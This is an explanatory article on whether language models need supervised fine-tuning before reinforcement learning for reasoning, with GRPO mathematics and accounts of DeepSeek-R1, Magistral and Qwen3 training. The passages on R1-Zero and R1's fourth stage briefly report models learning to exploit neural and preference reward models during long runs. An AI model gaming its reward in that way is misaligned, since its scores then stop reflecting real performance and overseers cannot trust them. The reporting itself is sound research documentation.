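# Whether Language Models Need Supervised Fine-Tuning on Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning

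## What the two training stages do

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers usually build one in two stages, starting from a model already trained on a large body of text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example solutions one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own solutions, and a program rewards the ones that end in the right answer.

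This order, SFT-then-RL, is standard. Since early 2025, several groups have skipped the worked solutions and started with RL (direct RL), and some have produced models that reason well. Researchers now disagree about whether SFT achieves anything that RL alone cannot.

### One word problem through both stages

In a primary-school math problem, a baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 31. How many rolls are left? The answer is 17.

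A model is first trained on problems like this during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token in web pages, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions. Given the baker's question, it may work out the answer, or it may write a second question about a baker, since worksheets often list one question after another. A correct solution is one of many possible continuations, and its probability may be high or low.

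SFT raises that probability directly. Someone supplies a solution: "6 × 8 = 48 rolls. 48 − 31 = 17. Answer: 17." The steps between question and answer are the reasoning trace (papers also say rationale or chain of thought). People can write the traces, or a stronger model can. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training pushes down:

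$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the trace followed by the answer, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the next token of the example, given everything before it. If the text so far ends in "6 × 8 =" and the model assigns "48" a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9, it would add only 0.11. Training therefore corrects the model at every token of the trace, including in text that it might never have produced unaided. However, the loss measures only how well the model predicts the supplied wording. Selling 31 rolls also means selling three full trays and seven more rolls, which leaves 24 − 7 = 17, but assigning a high probability to that solution would not lower the loss.

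Outcome-based RL gives full credit for it. The training data are now just questions and final answers. The model samples a complete response, or rollout, and a checker extracts the final answer and compares it with 17. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, write the objective in a form equivalent to this:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[\,v(y,a)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

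The reward $v(y,a)$ is 1 if the answer in response $y$ matches the correct answer $a$, and 0 otherwise. Papers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a response gets 1 if two errors in its reasoning cancel out, and 0 if its only error is in the last subtraction.

The second term is optional. It penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, usually the model at the start of RL. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the term on the grounds that a model learning to write long traces has to move far from its starting point anyway. According to Nathan Lambert's lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, most RL on single-turn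 mathematics now omits it too, while developers of long-running agents have begun to restore it for stability.

### Why a group that agrees has nothing to teach

The objective says what to maximise. An algorithm still has to turn ones and zeros into changes of weights, and a very common choice is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor PPO, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO gets that estimate from the model's other attempts at the same question:

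1. The model samples a group of $G$ rollouts for one question.
2. The checker gives each rollout a reward $r_i$.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each rollout by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation: $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$.
4. An update raises the probability of every token in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest, with a cap on how much any one update can change.

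Suppose two of eight rollouts on the baker's problem reach 17. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The model shifts towards whatever the two correct rollouts did differently from the six wrong ones.

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the reward contributes no update. The same happens if all eight succeed. If the run keeps a KL penalty, that term can still act on the question, but only by pulling the model back towards the reference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the exact form of the first GRPO update on a question with $k$ correct rollouts out of $G$. It is a fixed direction, from the average wrong rollout towards the average right one, multiplied by the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$.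 The multiplier is 0.5 for an even split, 0.43 for two correct out of eight, and zero when all rollouts fail or all succeed.

How often does a useful group turn up? If the model solves a question with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^G$ and all succeed with probability $p^G$. The chance of a mixed group is what remains:

$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

A trainer could also keep sampling until one success and one failure have both appeared. *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, a 2025 proposal for doing without groups, puts the expected number of rollouts for that at $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, a formula derived there to show how costly the practice gets. Both quantities depend heavily on $p$:

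| Success rate $p$ | Mixed group, $G=8$ | Mixed group, $G=64$ | Expected rollouts to see both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 47% | about 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6.2% | about 1,000 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | never |

This table contains most of the argument for a first stage. If SFT raises a model's success rate from one in a thousand to one in ten, groups of eight samples with both successes and failures become about 70 times as common, which gives RL a signal to learn from. A developer could in principle get the same signal at $p=0.001$ by sampling more, but no amount of sampling helps if $p$ is exactly zero.

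Real training sets contain many problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, over 64 attempts each. At $G=8$, 44% of the problems would give no gradient, and at $G=64$, 17% still would. The model always solved 7% of the problems and never solved 4%. It may still be able to solve some of that 4%, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails 64 times in a row about half the time. Learning from reward on one of these problems alone is ruled out only if the model can never solve it.

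*DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps drawing questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. This keeps out groups that provide no learning signal, but the model still learns nothing from the discarded questions. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size causes hard questions to be discarded repeatedly, which biases training towards questions of medium difficulty. It proposes varying the number of rollouts by question.

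### What the model brings to RL

RL trains a model on its own samples, so the outcome depends heavily on what those samples look like at the start. We use "reasoning prior" to mean a model's tendency to reason in certain ways before RL begins, whatever its source.

Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For a single question, this is $1-(1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the probability that any one response is correct. A model with $p=0.001$ has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1000 of 63%. Lambert gives the standard estimator, which is to draw $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Two correct responses out of eight give a pass@4 of 79%. Pass@k also helps distinguish two possible effects of RL. If pass@1 rises while pass@k at large $k$ stays flat or falls, RL has made the model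 more reliable at what it could already do, which researchers call sharpening. If both rise, they call it expansion. Lambert lists whether RL discovers new abilities or elicits those already learned in pretraining among the field's open questions.

SFT is only one possible source of a prior. Ordinary pretraining text already contains worked solutions, and developers can add continued pretraining (also called mid-training), which is more next-token prediction on selected text before any fine-tuning. *DeepSeekMath* reports the effect of continued pretraining on a model of 1.3 billion parameters, scored on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The model began at 2.9%. Another 400 billion tokens of general text left it at 2.9%, and 150 billion tokens of mathematics after that raised it to 19.1%. The choice of text mattered a good deal, since training on collections made up mostly or wholly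 of scientific papers hardly changed the score.

Prompting can also get a model to reason, without further training. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) put a few examples before the questions they gave to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% when the examples included reasoning and 20.9% when they gave only answers. On GSM8K, including reasoning raised the score only from 3.0% to 3.1%. These results suggest that a prompt can bring out a reasoning habit the model learned in pretraining, but can do little if the model didn't learn one.

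The SFT stage can be large or small. Laboratories call a small one a cold start when its only purpose is to prepare a model for RL. Its traces can be free-form or follow a decomposition template, a fixed list of steps, written by people, that every solution to a type of task follows (for example, "count what was made, count what went, subtract").

### How imitation came first

Training a system to imitate people and then improving it by reward is an older idea than reasoning models. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that year, first on human expert games and then on games against itself. A year later, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100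 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained an identical network to predict expert moves. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero outplayed it within 24 hours. The paper's introduction warns that human data "may impose a ceiling" on how well a system can perform.

AlphaGo Zero is a weaker precedent for direct RL than its frequent citation suggests. A game of Go between two copies of a bad player still has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero got a usable signal from its first random game. Silver and colleagues also ran a search at every move, which gave the network a better move to aim for as well as a result at the end. A language model that fails the baker's problem eight times out of eight gets neither signal. Direct RL also starts with a model pretrained on an enormous amount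 of human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero started from nothing.

The two-stage order took hold for language models in 2022 with OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on human rankings of outputs for 33,000 prompts, and then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts, starting from the fine-tuned model. The reward was a learned estimate of what people prefer and involved no checkable answer, but researchers also used the same sequence for mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO on a model that had already been through SFT, scored its outputs with a learned reward model, and raised its GSM8K accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2%.

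STaR, published the same year as InstructGPT, is closer to current practice. Zelikman and colleagues had the model write reasoning traces for many questions, kept those that led to the right answer, and fine-tuned the original model on them. They then repeated the process, using the improved model to write the next traces. They pointed out that this approximates policy-gradient RL with a 0/1 reward, because traces with wrong answers are discarded and contribute nothing to the gradient. GPT-J trained this way scored 68.8% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 60.0% when fine-tuned on answers alone.

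It also ran into the zero-signal problem early. The loop stalled once the model stopped solving new questions, so Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for a trace that led there, and trained on the trace with the hint removed. Adding hints raised the CommonsenseQA score to 72.5%. In an arithmetic test, one round with hints raised accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. Without hints, the model mostly failed at sums of one length until it could do sums one digit shorter. This affects how to read the table above, because a question's success rate is not fixed, and practice on easier questions can raise the rate on a harder one from near zero. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get the loop started even on arithmetic.

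According to Lambert, RL for reasoning only became viable with base models from about 2024 onwards. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which was trained with a cold start followed by large-scale RL, and R1-Zero, which had no SFT stage.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about the first stage tend to conflate four claims that need different evidence: that SFT is necessary, that it is helpful, that it is harmful, and that something else can replace it.

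One successful RL run without SFT is enough to refute the strongest claim, that every model needs SFT first. *DAPO* applied RL directly to a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school math competition, from near zero to 50%. SFT may still be necessary for particular models and tasks, but this is hard to show because a run without it can fail for other reasons. With plain GRPO, the same base model reached only 30% in *DAPO*, and someone might have blamed the missing SFT for that result. Changes to the RL method raised the score to 50%, and the last of them, dynamic sampling, accounted for the rise from 42%.

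Even when SFT is unnecessary, it can greatly reduce the amount of sampling needed or lead to a better final model. Showing either benefit requires comparing two runs that differ only in the first stage and have the same total computing budget.

SFT could also do harm. Yu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which close imitation concentrates the model's probability on a few ways of answering and removes the variety that RL needs. If a model answers a question almost identically every time, its success rate is near 0 or 1, so the answers sampled in a group usually all get the same reward and give RL no signal to learn from. SFT on the same traces could still help a weak model, even if it makes a strong model's answers less varied.

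The claim that SFT can be replaced causes the most confusion, because some people mean replacing the human-written traces and others mean replacing the whole stage. Pang and colleagues argue that for tasks with a fixed solution procedure, traces written by a language model can replace those written by people, which removes the human annotator but keeps the SFT stage. Replacing the stage itself means getting the prior from somewhere else, such as continued pretraining or a prompt. A direct-RL run on a base model whose pretraining text was full of worked solutions shows that the model didn't need the SFT stage, but not whether it needed the solutions.

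## Laboratories' accounts of training with and without the first stage

The best-known reasoning model made without SFT is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek introduced it in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and later revised the paper for Nature. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) changes one headline score, and the Nature supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives a different reason for adding SFT to the next model, R1. People often confuse the two models. For example, Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) credits "pure reinforcement learning" with creating R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero that way, but R1 also went through SFT twice.

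### R1-Zero: a template, two rules and 10,400 steps

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (37 billion active per token) and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company skipped SFT because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. It put each question into a short template for a conversation in which an assistant first thinks and then answers, with one pair of tags around the reasoning and another around the answer. DeepSeek left out advice on how to reason, such as an instruction to check one's work, so that it could see which habits RL produced.

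DeepSeek rewarded the model equally for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning inside the designated tags. A program checked answers against a reference solution or, for code, a set of tests. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network as the judge because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

GRPO then ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. DeepSeek kept a small KL penalty but replaced the reference copy with the current model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. In the supplement, DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, assuming $2 per GPU-hour and excluding pretraining.

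R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with a majority vote over several responses. The single-response figure was 71.0% in the January version of the paper, and some later papers still use that number for comparison. DeepSeek-V3, made from the same base model with conventional post-training, scored 39.2%. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, R1-Zero's accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%.

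These starting scores matter as much as the final ones. If the base model solves a question 15.6% of the time, 93% of 16-rollout groups will contain both correct and incorrect answers. The score is an average, and the model almost never solved some questions, but RL had plenty of signal from the first step.

Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the model received no reward for length itself. DeepSeek's paper calls this growth "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation", which is an overstatement, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both accuracy and length jumped.

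DeepSeek also counted ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as common over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. Longer responses contain more of most words, so the raw count exaggerates the change in the model's habits. Determining whether RL created those habits or amplified ones from pretraining requires tests of the base model.

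R1-Zero's traces were hard to read. They mixed Chinese and English, which DeepSeek attributes to a pretraining corpus mostly in those two languages, and the text after the reasoning gave only the final answer. The model also got worse at following instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys explicit requirements such as a word limit, the base model scored 58.6%, R1-Zero 46.6% and DeepSeek-V3 86.1%. Apart from the tags, the reward did not depend on whether R1-Zero followed instructions about form.

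### Where R1's cold-start traces came from

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. SFT on a few thousand long reasoning traces (the cold start).
2. RL on checkable questions, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. A second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples. Roughly 600,000 were reasoning traces sampled from the stage-two model, and the rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
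4. A second round of RL, which added learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them in longer runs.

The third stage restarted from DeepSeek-V3-Base, so R1 did not inherit the weights trained in the cold start. The cold start affected R1 only through the traces that the stage-two model generated.

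To build R1's cold-start data, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero traces for each of several thousand prompts and kept those that were readable and reached the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model used these as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3 also tidied the reasoning and summaries and translated each trace into the language of its question. DeepSeek preferred first-person traces that began with an analysis of the problem and included reflection and checking. People set the style and did much of the selection, but the solutions came largely from a model trained directly with RL, so R1 is poor evidence that human demonstrations are needed.

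DeepSeek's stated reasons for the cold start also changed. The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* cites instability early in RL, readability, and better performance from a trace format designed with human priors. In the supplement, DeepSeek calls the motive "primarily product-driven" and focuses on user experience. It also warns that the first-person style could lead users to place unwarranted trust in the model.

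The revised paper gives scores for each stage, which help to separate these motives (all figures are percentages):

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 75.8 | 50.0 | 46.6 |
| R1 after cold start | 59.0 | 58.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 | 71.7 |
| R1 after first RL | 74.0 | 73.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 72.0 |
| R1 after second SFT | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 78.1 |
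| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 83.3 |

Fine-tuning on a few thousand traces raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, which shows how much SFT can do when a stronger model has already found the solutions. The finished R1 was much better than R1-Zero at programming contests (LiveCodeBench) and at following instructions. The evidence that R1 is better is weaker in mathematics and science. R1 leads by 1.9 points on AIME, about half a problem on a 30-problem test, but trails by 9.3 points on CNMO, a Chinese high-school competition, and by 4.3 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The January claim that R1 performed better had stronger support when R1-Zero's AIME score was given as 71.0%.

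Comparing R1-Zero with R1 does not isolate the effect of the cold start, because R1-Zero also had a higher length limit, had no language reward, and used 101,000 GPU-hours to R1's 41,000. R1's lower compute use is also a misleading argument for SFT, since its cold start relied on traces from the R1-Zero run and so depended on that run's compute.

### Language mixing and the reward that fixed it

The language-consistency reward is the share of words in the trace that are in the target language. DeepSeek measured its effect on a 7-billion-parameter model that it had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. With the reward, the model's traces stayed in one language throughout RL. Math accuracy stayed about the same and coding accuracy fell slightly, a loss DeepSeek accepted to make the traces more readable. DeepSeek did not publish the same comparison for R1 itself.

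Without the language-consistency reward, consistency declined steadily during RL, even though the model had trained on the same cold-start data as R1. SFT had taught the model to write in one language, but RL weakened this behavior because it rewarded only the answer. The language-consistency reward therefore seems to matter more than the first stage for keeping a model's reasoning in a single language.

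In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral AI reports that it nearly eliminated language mixing in a model that had no cold start, without hurting performance on reasoning tasks. Its early RL runs had produced traces that mixed English, Chinese and Russian. Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. This bonus was small compared with the 1.0 earned by a correct, well-formatted answer.

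### Mistral's runs with and without traces

That model was Magistral Medium. RL raised its score from 26.8% to 73.6% on AIME 2024 and from 29.1% to 59.4% on LiveCodeBench. This is weaker evidence for direct RL than R1-Zero is, because Mistral started from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and instruction data often contain worked solutions. The run shows that a developer can do without traces from a reasoning model, but it doesn't show that all earlier SFT was unnecessary.

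Mistral also selected its training questions carefully, keeping 38,000 of 699,000 math problems. One model attempted each problem 16 times, and Mistral discarded the problems it never solved or solved too easily. Mistral then trained a 24-billion-parameter model with RL on the remaining problems and used that stronger model to grade the original collection again. This recovered hard problems that had been discarded because the first model never solved them. Choosing questions that suit the model addresses the shortage of mixed groups, which SFT can also address by making the model better at the questions.

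Mistral then trained three versions of Mistral Small 3, a 24-billion-parameter model: one with SFT on Magistral Medium's traces, one with RL only, and one with SFT followed by RL. Laboratories seldom publish such comparisons.

| Test (%) | RL only | SFT only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 46.4 | 52.2 | 55.8 |
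| MATH-500 | 95.4 | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 63.4 | 68.2 |

SFT-then-RL beat RL alone by 5 to 11 points on AIME and by 9 on LiveCodeBench, while the two scored nearly the same on MATH-500 and GPQA. This is good evidence that a first stage can help a model that doesn't strictly need one. However, the comparison doesn't control for total compute. The SFT traces came from a larger model that had gone through its own RL run, so the benefit is partly due to that model's training.

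Mistral also found that the cold-started model had much lower entropy, meaning that its responses varied less. Mistral tried to encourage exploration by loosening GRPO's cap on raising the probability of unlikely tokens. The lower entropy fits the worry that SFT removes variety that RL needs, although RL still improved the model.

### Smaller models: two laboratories disagree

DeepSeek had drawn a less favourable conclusion about RL on smaller models. It ran more than 10,000 steps of RL on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model that *DAPO* used, and the resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 72.6% after SFT alone on the 800,000 examples from R1's third stage. In Mistral's experiment, by contrast, RL alone matched SFT on AIME.

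The starting success rate may explain part of the gap. *DAPO* reports that Qwen2.5-32B began near zero on AIME, whereas the 24-billion-parameter checkpoint in a related Mistral experiment began at 32.2%. The teachers also differed. R1 is much larger than Qwen2.5-32B and scored 79.8% on AIME, while Magistral Medium scored 73.6%, so DeepSeek's student had more to gain from imitation. *DAPO* reports 50% for the same Qwen model with a better RL method, still far below the 72.6% that DeepSeek's student reached through imitation.

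When DeepSeek applied RL directly to two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not meaningfully improve, and their responses grew longer but became repetitive. Direct RL worked on models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek advises researchers to use large models when they test RL without SFT.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because the same supplement reports a success with a 7-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which specialises in mathematics, with about 10,000 RL updates. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned version. The obvious difference is the mathematical training before RL, which may have compensated for the model's small size, though DeepSeek didn't test that explanation directly.

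### Cold starts in other open models

Most other published recipes keep the first stage, and several developers say they want it to be small. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives the clearest explanation. The team removed questions that an existing model could answer without written reasoning, then sampled solutions to the rest from QwQ-32B, an earlier reasoning model. The team discarded solutions with wrong answers, repetition, apparent guesswork, mixed languages, or a summary that contradicted the reasoning. It wanted to teach basic reasoning patterns without pushing for high accuracy, so that RL would have room to improve the model. It therefore prefers few examples and few training steps.

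Qwen then ran RL on only 3,995 questions, which had to be new to the model, hard, and still learnable after the cold start. The largest Qwen3 model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1% during this stage. Qwen trained its smaller models to match the output probabilities of larger ones instead of putting them through the full sequence. It says this gave better results with a tenth of the GPU-hours.

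As with R1, an RL-trained model supplied the traces. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a comparison of open models, lists QwQ-32B as the product of RL on Qwen2.5-32B, citing a Qwen blog post. A cold start of this kind passes on what a model learned in an earlier RL run, using much less compute than repeating the run.

Vision-language models are trained in a similar order. Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), describe an SFT phase that teaches effective reasoning in a standard format across many kinds of task. They give the base model more credit than this phase, suggesting that it "arguably sets the upper bound" for the results of RL. They cite its higher pass@k than a comparable model on a set of visual math questions. This shows that the base model was a stronger starting point, but not that it limits what RL can achieve.

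Meituan's *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) uses the term "cold start" for two steps. The first is mid-training on varied reasoning data, partly to increase the model's potential for RL, and the second is a compact SFT phase that adds formal proofs and tool use.

A more recent paper, *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026), trains small models to reason through code in a format called THINC. Before SFT, a 4-billion-parameter model with tool prompts averaged 62.9% across the benchmarks. SFT lowered that to 48.1%, and RL raised it to 78.0%, so about half of the 29.9-point gain from RL only recovered the accuracy lost in SFT. The 1.7-billion-parameter version went from 30.2% to 18.1% and then to 42.7%. The paper says the drop is by design, since SFT is there to teach the format. A low score after SFT therefore doesn't mean the final model will be poor, but these figures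 don't show how much the same RL would have improved the original model in its own format.

| Model | Reasoning SFT before RL | Source of the traces | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | No | None | Leave exploration free of human patterns |
| R1 | Yes, a few thousand traces | Mainly rewritten R1-Zero outputs | Readability and user experience; at first also stability and accuracy |
| Magistral Medium | No, but starts from an instruct model | None | See how far RL alone can go |
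| Magistral Small | Yes | Mainly Magistral Medium | Build the strongest small model |
| Qwen3 (largest models) | Yes, deliberately small | QwQ-32B | Teach basic patterns and leave room for RL |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | Yes | Purpose-built datasets for each domain | Effective reasoning in a standard format |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | Yes, after mid-training | General, formal and tool-use data | Stronger reasoning |
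| THINC-4B | Yes | Traces in the THINC format | Teach the format |

### How far to trust these accounts

R1-Zero settles one point. A strong base model can make very large gains in mathematics and programming with no separate SFT stage.

R1-Zero is much weaker evidence that reasoning can arise from reward alone. According to the supplement, DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data included a "significant volume of reasoning trace data", and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not intentionally add synthetic data. Partly to address this concern, it ran an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Qwen released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first of the current reasoning models. The release date rules out traces copied from o1, but not worked solutions from textbooks and math forums.

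The label "base model" is also getting less informative. The GLM team put 50 million instruction examples, including multimodal reasoning problems, into pretraining. A worked solution has much the same effect in pretraining as in SFT, since both stages train the model to predict the next token. Two laboratories could therefore train on similar solutions while only one reports using SFT.

Published recipes are also a selected sample. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book based on runs with one or a few GPUs, complains that the literature mostly records the small fraction of runs that worked. This selection matters here because a failed attempt at direct RL would suggest that some models need SFT. DeepSeek's report of its failures at 7 and 16 billion parameters is therefore valuable, though those runs might have succeeded with a better RL method.

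The popularity of cold starts is weak evidence that they are necessary, as is Verma's advice to developers with small budgets to get SFT working first. A cold start needs little compute once a laboratory has a good teacher. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 GPU-hours creating its SFT data, a twentieth of what it spent training R1-Zero. A developer would reasonably include a stage that takes so little compute for a modest gain in accuracy, or just for more readable output.

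## Mathematical results on when reward alone can teach reasoning

Suppose a model must get ten steps right to solve a problem, and it gets each step right independently with probability 0.5. It solves the problem with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about once in 1,000 tries. With a probability of 0.9 per step, it succeeds about once in 3 tries. The last column of this table gives the chance that eight rollouts include both a success and a failure, which GRPO needs in order to learn from the reward.

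| Success per step | Ten steps solved | Thirty steps solved | Mixed group, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in a billion | 0.8% |
| 0.7 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 44,000 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 1 in 9 | 1 in 800 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 24 | 97% |

A modest change in the prior can therefore determine whether the model earns any reward during RL. This may be why an initial stage of supervised fine-tuning seems essential for one model and useless for a slightly better one. The calculation underestimates real models' chances of success, because they sometimes notice and correct a mistake and because real problems often have more than one solution.

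Several groups have proved more general results about when reward alone is enough. They all had to replace the language model with something much simpler, so their assumptions matter as much as their conclusions.

### Coverage: what the starting model must already contain

GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning that the model trains on its own current samples. Such a method cannot directly reinforce a response that it never samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, make this precise with a coverage coefficient:

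$$C_{\text{cov}} = \sup_{x,y} \frac{\pi^{\star}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of RL, and $\pi^{\star}$ is the best model for the given reward and KL penalty. The coefficient is roughly the number of responses one must draw from the starting model to get a good one. In the ten-step problem with a weak KL penalty, it is about 1,000 if the starting model gets each step right with probability 0.5, and about 3 if that probability is 0.9.

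Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm has two options. It can check the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses, which is hopeless for text, or it must draw a number of samples at least proportional to

$$\min\{\,C_{\text{cov}},\; e^{1/(2\beta)},\; e^{\beta^2 d/2}\,\}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty and $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters. The proof hides the reward behind a single response that the starting model rarely produces. An algorithm can sample the starting model until that response appears, which takes about $C_{\text{cov}}$ draws. Alternatively, it can search for parameter settings that make the response likely, which takes time exponential in $d$.

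The number of reward checks can stay low even when coverage is poor. SpannerSampling, an algorithm from Foster and colleagues, draws many responses but checks a pair only if it differs enough from those already checked. The number of samples still grows with $C_{\text{cov}}$. Fewer checks would help if a human expert had to grade each proof. In mathematics with known answers, however, checking takes almost no compute and generating long responses takes most of it, so poor coverage remains a problem.

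The theorem holds regardless of where the starting model's coverage comes from, so it does not show that SFT is necessary. The coefficient applies to whole responses, but Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, a learner that explores token by token can depend on coverage of individual tokens. In the ten-step problem, the ratio would be 2 at each step rather than 1,024 for the whole solution.

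The theorem covers models with fixed features, roughly like a network in which RL trains only the last layer. It also uses a single question, so the learner cannot practise on easier ones first, whereas STaR progressed from short sums to longer ones. The theorem is therefore compatible with the experiments on models pretrained from scratch in which RL exceeds the base model's pass@k.

A language model's coverage is never exactly zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the softmax function, which produces a model's output probabilities, gives every permitted finite response a nonzero probability. The practical limit is the number of responses that can be sampled.

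They measured this limit by counting the questions that models solved at least once before and after RL, with at least 1,024 attempts per question in their main comparisons. After RL, ProRL-1.5B-v2 solved 48 questions it had not solved before and failed 175 it had previously solved, while 2,388 were solved both before and after. RL often made the questions in this last group much easier for models to solve. On a set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, RL raised a model's first-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but the model solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts both before and after RL.

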